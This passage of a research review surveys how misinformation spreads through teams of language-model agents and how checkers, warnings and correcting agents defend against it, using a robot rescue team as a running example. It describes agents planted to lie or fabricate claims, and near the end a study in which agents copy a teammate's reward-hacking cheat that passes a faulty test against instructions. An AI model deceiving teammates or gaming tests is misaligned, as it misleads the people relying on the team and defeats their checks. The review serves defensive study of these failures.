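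In each debate, three agents discussed a question for three to five turns after one, two or all three had read the same false passage. The group then either voted or took the last speaker's answer. Becker and colleagues call the second method consensus. The debates used only passages that two judge models had agreed were misleading, so the results concern unusually effective misinformation. On the moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points.

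Three agents might do better than one just because there are three of them. To separate this from the effect of talking, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a silent vote, in which three copies of the model answered independently and as many had read the passage as in the debate. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse debate did than the silent vote when the debaters also decided by voting. Each range covers the three models tested.

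| Agents that read the false passage | Factual knowledge | Moral judgment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 to +2 | −1 to +2 | −2 to +4 |
| one | −4 to +1 | −12 to −7 | −8 to −2 |
| two | −1 to +19 | +14 to +21 | −7 to +14 |
| three | +6 to +18 | +11 to +24 | −7 to +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on moral questions it was worse for every model. Two agents that haven't read the passage can outvote the third, but in a debate the third may persuade one of them. A debating team can therefore look robust to one misinformed member even though debate made it slightly less robust. With two or three misinformed agents, the silent vote usually goes wrong, so debate has room to improve the result. Llama-3.3 was the exception on common-sense questions, where debate did worse than the silent vote however many agents had read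 the passage.

Even where debate helped, three agents that had all read the passage were still 16 to 45 points less accurate after debating than a single agent that hadn't read it.

The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive. Becker and colleagues examined agents that had not read the passage and disagreed with someone after the first turn. On factual questions, these agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer in 10 to 32 percent of cases and to another uninformed agent's answer in 26 to 39 percent. The gap was wider on the other tasks. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with its teammates so often, which gave it more chances to persuade one of them.

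Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first. Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, consensus was therefore 6 to 13 points less accurate than voting on moral questions for all three models, and on common-sense questions for one. In an earlier set of runs, the misinformed agent always spoke last, which made it look far more persuasive than its peers on factual questions for two of the models.

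The simplest remedy was to tell all the agents, in one sentence, that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and that they should check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped in fewer combinations, raising accuracy in those by 6 to 10 points. When the passage was true, the warning did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Adding a verifier agent never raised accuracy. The verifier listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the debaters had already stated their answers.

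### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yan and colleagues found that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony. Becker and colleagues found that a misinformed agent persuades others no better than any other dissenter, and often less well. In their common-sense task, the truth spread more easily than misinformation. One agent with a helpful true passage gave the group 48 to 81 percent of the gain it got when all three agents had the passage, while one misinformed agent caused only 25 to 28 percent of the loss that three caused.

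In the object stories, an honest agent also saw the last move, and the groups usually found the truth when the deceiver left without testifying. When the deceiver does testify, the honest witness can contradict the deceiver's conclusion but can't refute it. In the turnip story, Lucas knows that he moved the turnip to the pantry. Hannah claims that it went back to the bottle afterwards, and Lucas's observation doesn't rule this out. Likewise, if Medic truthfully reports that the bridge was down at 9:25 and Scout falsely adds that a crew reopened it at 9:50, Medic's report doesn't show that Scout is lying. Invented later moves were the most damaging of the three kinds of lie.

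In the debates, by contrast, every agent has the whole question and can try to answer it from its own knowledge. Becker and colleagues note that an uninformed dissenter usually has the right answer, which partly explains why it persuades more agents than the misinformed one does. A better explanation is therefore that a false claim spreads easily when listeners have no information that would refute it.

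The experiments differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast. Becker and colleagues count only listeners that had already disagreed with the speaker, while most of the agents in the object stories started with no opinion. One or two honest agents also supported the false location by truthfully saying they had last seen the object there. The two studies used different models as well. Speaking order can't explain the deceiver's success, because all the agents in the object stories speak at the same time. Neither study varied the listeners' ability to refute the claim while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation fits the results but remains untested. One test would be to repeat the turnip story with an extra agent that watched the pantry until the end.

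### Errors passed down a chain

In many systems, agents pass work from one to the next instead of discussing it. For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates with them, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's text.

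The paper uses Boeing's costs to illustrate the danger. If the Researcher reports $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion, the Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 percent. The Writer then attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the Reviewer approves a coherent paragraph about a rise that did not occur.

Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the Researcher's step, changing amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. To detect the errors in each agent's text, they had GPT-4o flag suspicious claims without access to the sources, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

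| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparing numbers | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the Analyst turned figures into calculations, and hardly changed at the Reviewer's stage. Some of the decline may be harmless, because detection also falls when an agent leaves out a wrong number. In a second version of the chain, without any checks, only 66 percent of the altered numbers remained after the Writer's step.

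Singh and Pawar used that second version to test how the timing of checks affects errors. Without checks, 60.7 percent of the errors remained at the end. A single check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4 percent, while the same check after every handover reduced it to 16.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favours early checking, because no agent was left to act on what the final check found. The check also requires correct figures for comparison, which a team often lacks. Still, the first check alone caught 75 percent of the errors, and all three together caught 77 percent, which is a good reason to check a claim before another agent uses it.

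Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite trend. Their chains of two or three agents wrote about ten well-known topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and each agent revised what the earlier ones had written. The researchers split each text into single claims and scored the text from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 for the first text to 0.27 for the last. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35 percent were errors that were corrected, 21 percent were errors left unchanged, and 7 percent were errors that got worse. The agents also deleted some claims and made some correct ones wrong, and factual accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

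Part of this improvement probably reflects which model wrote last. The average scores for GPT-5.3 and Llama-3-70B exactly match the averages for the first and third positions, so GPT-5.3 seems to have written first and Llama third in every main run. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored about 0.27 and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33. The score of 0.33 is still well below the 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first, so revising earlier drafts seems to help.

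Later agents have a much better chance of noticing a mistake in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains than in Singh and Pawar's. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents all see the original question and every earlier text, and the topics are familiar to the models. Singh and Pawar's later agents see neither the filings nor the Researcher's original figures, so they have no reason to question a plausible but wrong amount. The same difference may separate the object stories from the debates, though no experiment isolates it in either case.

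### False memories that outlast their source

Agents that keep memories and publish their beliefs can preserve a falsehood beyond a single discussion. Psychologists call a false memory shared by many people the Mandela effect. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the language-model agents it tested were highly vulnerable to something similar. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how such false beliefs form and last in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*.

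The main experiments put one fabricator among five honest agents for ten rounds. The fabricator promotes a made-up claim, for example that a company has released a product that does not exist. All the agents exchange messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. The fabricator posts articles supporting its claim on this web, and so does any honest agent that comes to accept the claim.

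The researchers tested 540 such claims on ten models. When asked about a claim directly, with no other information, the models accepted it at most 9 percent of the time. After ten rounds, between 34 and 96 percent of the honest agents accepted it, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. Claude Sonnet 5 agents accepted claims least often, averaging 35 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 40 percent and GPT-5.5 at 50 percent. Qwen3-32B rejected every claim when asked directly, but its agents accepted them 94.5 percent of the time after ten rounds.

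The simulated web partly explains these numbers. It contained no page that mentioned the invented thing until the fabricator wrote one, so a search could turn up support for the claim but no denial. Rates stayed high even when honest agents were not allowed to publish, so the fabricator's own articles and messages were enough to spread the belief. Being able to check a claim by reasoning gave only limited protection. Among the Qwen models, acceptance was 98 percent for claims about commerce, where new products appear all the time, and 72 percent for claims about mathematics.

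Yu and colleagues then silenced the fabricator after five rounds, in groups of two of the smaller models. By round ten, acceptance of the false claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, so the claim persisted without the fabricator, as it had in the object stories.

They also compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Honest agents that accept the claim |
|---|---|
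| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending a correction to every honest agent | 27.8% |

The reminder helped much less than Becker and colleagues' warning did at its best. That warning identified which information to distrust and sent agents back to questions they could often answer themselves. A reminder to judge the evidence helps little when almost all the available evidence supports the claim. The corrections worked better because they gave agents specific information that contradicted the claim. Even so, more than a quarter of the agents kept the false belief after receiving a correction directly.

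### From answers to plans

The exact percentages will not hold for current systems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these experiments. Some of the models tested were already old, such as the GPT-4o mini that wrote Singh and Pawar's first set of reports. Yan and colleagues also limited their models' reasoning, setting effort to low for two and turning it off for the third. But more capable models are not reliably better at resisting false claims. Grok-4.5 was the best at pooling honest evidence but the worst at coping with a lie, and among the three smallest Qwen models, the larger ones accepted invented claims more often.

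The percentages also come from teams that always face a falsehood, often one chosen because it works. They measure how far misinformation spreads once it is present, but not how often a working team would encounter it.

In almost all of these experiments, agents give an answer but don't act on it. The object stories come closest to a planning task because agents must combine partial observations, as Scout, Carrier and Medic do, but these agents only vote. For a robot team, a wrong majority and a lack of consensus can have very different consequences. A majority for the wrong location corresponds to everyone driving to the fallen bridge. Without a consensus, the team might wait at camp, which may be safe, or its members might set off in different directions. The experiments also don't measure what agents believe about each other's beliefs, so they can't show how often a team would split because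 Carrier was wrong about what Medic had accepted.

There is some evidence that accepted falsehoods affect later choices. In a follow-up described by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026), Yu and colleagues asked the honest agents for three recommendations after the discussion. The nonexistent item appeared in 13 to 76 percent of the answers, depending on the model and on whether the agents could search again, and most of those answers ranked it first.

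A physical team has one advantage over the agents in these studies, which could only reread testimony, search or ask each other. If Carrier doubts a report about the bridge, it can drive to the river and look.

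## Deciding whom to believe

A team can fail by believing a bad source or by ignoring the only good one. Suppose that on 100 mornings, one robot warns that the bridge has collapsed while two teammates report that it is open, and the warning is true on 60 of them. The team will be wrong 40 times if it always believes the warning and 60 times if it always follows the majority. Making the team more sceptical of everyone only replaces one kind of error with the other. For example, the sceptical receiver in van Ditmarsch's logic rejects both lies and corrections.

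Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the same point about teams of language models. Human institutions get around this problem by making trust depend on circumstances. A court, for example, discounts testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but still protects a lone witness. Carrier could make fewer than 40 errors if it had a reason to treat some warnings differently, such as knowing which teammates had looked at the bridge since 9:20.

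### Finding a liar by contradiction

Overlapping reports can give Carrier such a reason. Suppose four scouts report to it. Exactly one of them sometimes lies, and the other three are always right. Two scouts that are both right cannot contradict each other, so Carrier can reason as follows:

1. Scout 1 says that the bridge is open, and scout 2 says that it is down. One of them is lying, so scouts 3 and 4 are honest.
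2. Scout 1 says that the tunnel is flooded, and scout 3 says that it is clear. Scout 3 is honest, so scout 1 is the liar.
3. Scout 2 is therefore honest too, and the bridge is down. Carrier can also discard everything else scout 1 has said, including claims that nobody contradicted.

The agents in Yan and colleagues' object stories could not get past the first step, because only two witnesses had seen the last move.

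Identifying the liar can also take a while. Suppose each lie contradicts one of the three honest scouts at random. Carrier can't identify the liar from the first lie, but each later lie has a two-thirds chance of contradicting a different scout, which reveals the liar. Carrier therefore needs 2.5 lies on average. If the liar lies in one decision out of five, that takes 12 or 13 decisions.

The method is no longer reliable if two of the four scouts may be lying. When scout 1 contradicts scouts 2 and 3, either scout 1 is lying or both of the others are. Carrier can be sure that scout 1 is lying only if it contradicts all three other scouts, since they would all have to be lying if scout 1 were honest. In general, if at most f scouts lie, Carrier can be sure a scout is lying only if it contradicts at least f + 1 others, by the same counting that makes f + 1 disjoint chains sufficient. Two liars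 can avoid detection by supporting each other's reports. Carrier then sees two pairs of scouts, each contradicting the other pair, and cannot tell from the reports which pair is honest.

Scouts can also contradict each other only about things that more than one of them can see. If only scout 1 can see the tunnel, it can lie about the tunnel indefinitely. An honest scout with outdated information can do as much damage as a second liar. If scout 2 lies about the tunnel and scout 3 reports a bridge that has since fallen, both may contradict scout 1, and Carrier will blame scout 1 even though it has always told the truth.

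### Four scouts and a listener

Anthropic tested whether its Claude models detect a liar. In the test, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it cannot observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of the situation, such as how fast one route is, and their reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter for the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

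The researchers compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once the liar has contradicted two other scouts. Newer models closed more of the gap between the first policy's results and the second's. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

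The experiment tests whether a model becomes suspicious without prompting. Anthropic concludes that all the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this unless prompted. That would help explain why a one-sentence warning worked so well in Becker and colleagues' debates. The test is also fairly easy for the listener, because there is only one liar and the overlap makes it possible to detect the lies.

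### When one agent has the decisive fact

The opposite failure appears in *hidden-profile* tasks, which *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces to the psychologists Stasser and Titus. A group chooses between options when the facts known to everyone favour the wrong one, and facts known only to individual members favour the right one. Suppose all the robots know that the bridge is wider and closer than the tunnel, but only Scout knows that it has collapsed. If the robots voted without first sharing what they knew, the team would choose the bridge. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks for language models, and argues that a group must draw out unshared evidence before it settles on an answer.

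In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model played 400 rounds. The better option won a majority in about 85 percent of rounds with Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17 to 36 percent with the other models, where a coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' mistakes came from failing to pool the facts rather than from poor reasoning.

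Mythos 5 did well at both tasks, so a model need not be bad at one to be good at the other. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, though, the model that was best at pooling honest testimony was worst at coping with a lie, and cautious observers reduced true majorities as well as false ones. Both patterns would result from applying the same level of trust to true and false claims.

The two tests are also difficult for different reasons. In the scout test, the listener receives every report and only has to weigh them. In a hidden-profile task, the agent with the decisive fact may never mention it, or may drop it once the others agree. More trusting listeners would not help if nobody has mentioned the fact. Neither test includes the hardest case for a rescue team, a lone dissenter who might be either the only witness or a liar.

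A sender's track record could help a receiver decide whether to believe it. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a model summarises how reliable its peers have been and uses the summary to weigh their answers. Even small models learned to do this fairly well, but when a model trusted the wrong peer, its accuracy usually dropped sharply. A hostile Scout could exploit this trust by reporting accurately for weeks before its first lie.

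### Tracing each claim to its source

A team can also put a checker between its agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, propose one that splits every message into single claims and stores them in a graph. The graph records where each claim came from, when it arrived, and which other claims support or contradict it. The checker compares each new claim with those it has already confirmed:

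- If the confirmed claims imply the new one, the checker passes it on.
- If they contradict it, the checker returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
- If they do neither, the claim is uncertain. Depending on the setting, the checker passes it on with a tag or first looks for outside evidence.

The researchers planted one false claim in teams built with three popular agent frameworks. The teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The table shows how often the claim stayed out of the final result and each defence's token use. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.

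| Defence | Claim kept out | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 101 seconds | 13,212 |
| Checker tags uncertain claims | 89% | 150 seconds | 20,789 |
| Checker verifies uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 179 seconds | 30,947 |
| Checker verifies all uncertain claims | 94% | 215 seconds | 56,314 |

Most of the benefit comes from the checker setting that uses the fewest tokens. Verifying everything adds five percentage points but nearly triples token use. The paper's main reported improvement, from 0.32 to over 0.89, is measured against agents that review their own messages. In a separate comparison, teams with no defence kept the claim out only 2 percent of the time.

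Under this measure, a run succeeds if the final result doesn't contain the false claim, even if the team never finishes its task. A fuller version of the paper keeps the measure but adds a "safe completion" rate. A rival defence that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder kept the claim out in 75 to 83 percent of runs, but its safe completion rate was only 5 to 21 percent. The claim graph scored between 83 and 99 percent on both measures.

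Protection was also weaker than the average in some cases. In LangGraph, a framework where a supervisor hands out all the work, the strictest setting kept the claim out of only 45 percent of general-knowledge runs when the claim was presented as a security warning.

Xie and colleagues also model how a false claim spreads. In its early stages, the claim gains ground if

pρ > r

Here p is the probability that hearing the claim from one neighbour makes an agent adopt it, and r is the rate at which agents drop it. The largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, ρ, tends to be higher in denser networks and is about 1.73 for one supervisor with three workers. In LangGraph teams without a defence, the fitted values were p = 0.42 and r = 0.08, so pρ was 0.73, far above r. With the checker on its lightest setting, p fell to 0.07, and the share of agents that held the claim at the end fell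 from 80 to 18 percent. But the fitted r was then zero, so pρ was still above it, at 0.12. By the paper's criterion, the checker slowed the claim's spread but did not stop it, so the claim might reach more agents in a longer mission.

The checker is also only as reliable as its confirmed claims. If it has confirmed that the bridge is open but ignores how old that claim is, it will treat a true report of the collapse as a contradiction and send it back to Scout for rewriting. A new claim that no evidence supports or refutes stays uncertain however carefully the checker traces it. Scout's lone report of a collapse may well be such a claim.

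### Correcting messages on the way

Some defences instead cut off agents that look suspicious, which also loses their useful work. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compared isolation with correction on common-sense questions. Teams under attack answered 16 percent correctly without a defence, 74 to 79 percent when the defence isolated suspicious agents, and 99 percent when it corrected them, which was about the same as with no attack.

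Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, present ARGUS, a system that adds an agent to rewrite false statements in messages before they arrive. In the first round, the agent monitors the channels that connect the most agents. It then guesses the purpose of the misinformation, and in later rounds it favours channels whose messages resemble that purpose.

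To test it, the researchers built MisinfoTask, a set of 108 tasks such as planning a country's switch to renewable energy. Each task comes with four to eight persuasive arguments for a false claim. The researchers planted these arguments in one agent's instructions, a shared database or the output of a tool. A language model then judged whether the team had succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three methods.

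| Model | No defence | Cutting off suspect agents | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4 | 68.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 65.6 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0 | 68.8 | 72.4 |

ARGUS helped all four models, by 7 points on average, but the teams remained well short of the 87 percent they reached without misinformation. Telling the correcting agent the relevant facts reduced the falsehood's influence only slightly further. Much of the remaining damage therefore probably doesn't come from gaps in the correcting agent's knowledge.

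The drawback is that the defence needs an extra agent to read nearly all the channels (all but one in these tests). Li and colleagues found that watching more channels generally improved the defence, but warned that too many interventions could reduce task success.

A more serious limit for robots is that Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts a model's existing knowledge. ARGUS can correct a false statement about how solar panels work, but a model can't learn from training whether a particular bridge fell at 9:20. If ARGUS wrongly changes a true report, the false version also seems to come from the original sender. And if every message passes through ARGUS, the team's chains are no longer disjoint, because they all share it.

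### Corrections that arrive late

A checker that knows the truth can still do harm if it reacts to old errors. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models agents that estimate a number, move towards their neighbours' estimates each round, and receive corrections based on an earlier round. The mathematics splits the whole network into separate equations of the form

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

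Here x is an error, k is the strength of the correction, and d is how many rounds out of date the correction is. The variable a is the share of the error that would remain after a round of discussion without correction. It is close to 1 when discussion alone hardly reduces the error.

Suppose Carrier's estimate of the river's depth has been 1 metre too high for several rounds, a is 1, and corrections are two rounds out of date. With a strength of 0.8, the error over the next eight rounds is 0.2, −0.6, −1.4, −1.56, −1.08, 0.04, 1.29 and 2.15 metres. The checker keeps pushing the estimate down when it is already too low, then makes the same mistake in the other direction, and the swings grow. With a strength of 0.3, the estimate overshoots by at most 0.26 metres and then settles on the true depth.

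For a close to 1, Itkin proves that the error dies away only if k is below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)):

| Rounds out of date | Limit on the correction strength |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

A slower checker must therefore make weaker corrections. If discussion halves the error each round, the limit on correction strength for a delay of two rounds rises to 0.78. If the agents' own messages are delayed as long as the corrections, the effect of discussion also counts towards the limit.

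A team with few checkers must also decide where to put them. Itkin adds them one at a time, placing each where it most reduces a measure of how far errors can spread through the network. This method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction. In an example with 15 agents in three tight groups, eight checkers placed this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and choosing the best-connected agents cut it only to 2.9, so connections alone are a poor guide to placement. The guarantee does not cover the error that a constant source of misinformation causes, and Itkin has not tested the method with language models.

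The evidence that real agents overshoot is weak. In one experiment, code outside the models computed the corrections, and the agents were instructed to follow them. At a strength of 0.5, when corrections were five rounds old, estimates landed on both sides of the truth in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. When corrections were current, this happened in at most 4 percent of runs. The result shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but it doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking behaves like the equation. A second experiment used 400 factual questions and a language model as the checker. The agents declined to answer so often that the data cannot show whether delay made their errors more or less variable.

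In Singh and Pawar's chain of report writers, later agents built on errors that nobody had caught, which is a better-supported reason to check early.

### Rejected claims that stay in the record

Once a checker has rejected a claim, the team must decide whether to delete it or keep it with a label. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how such labels affect the spread of cheating, rather than belief. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it. Each agent could see a record containing a teammate's cheat.

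An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (about 34 percent) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone in another experiment. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted and that an audit had later reversed the decision, 68 percent of agents copied it, compared with 96 percent when the record showed only the acceptance. These figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

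An agent can copy a cheat without believing anything false, because the code does pass the test. So the results don't show that agents would keep believing a rejected report. But Xie and colleagues found something similar with false claims. When their checker could detect such claims but not block them, it kept them out of only 3 percent of final results.

Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work stops the copying. In a robot team, deletion would remove the false reports that Carrier needs to identify a scout as unreliable. The team could keep those reports in a log that the checker reads but the planner does not.
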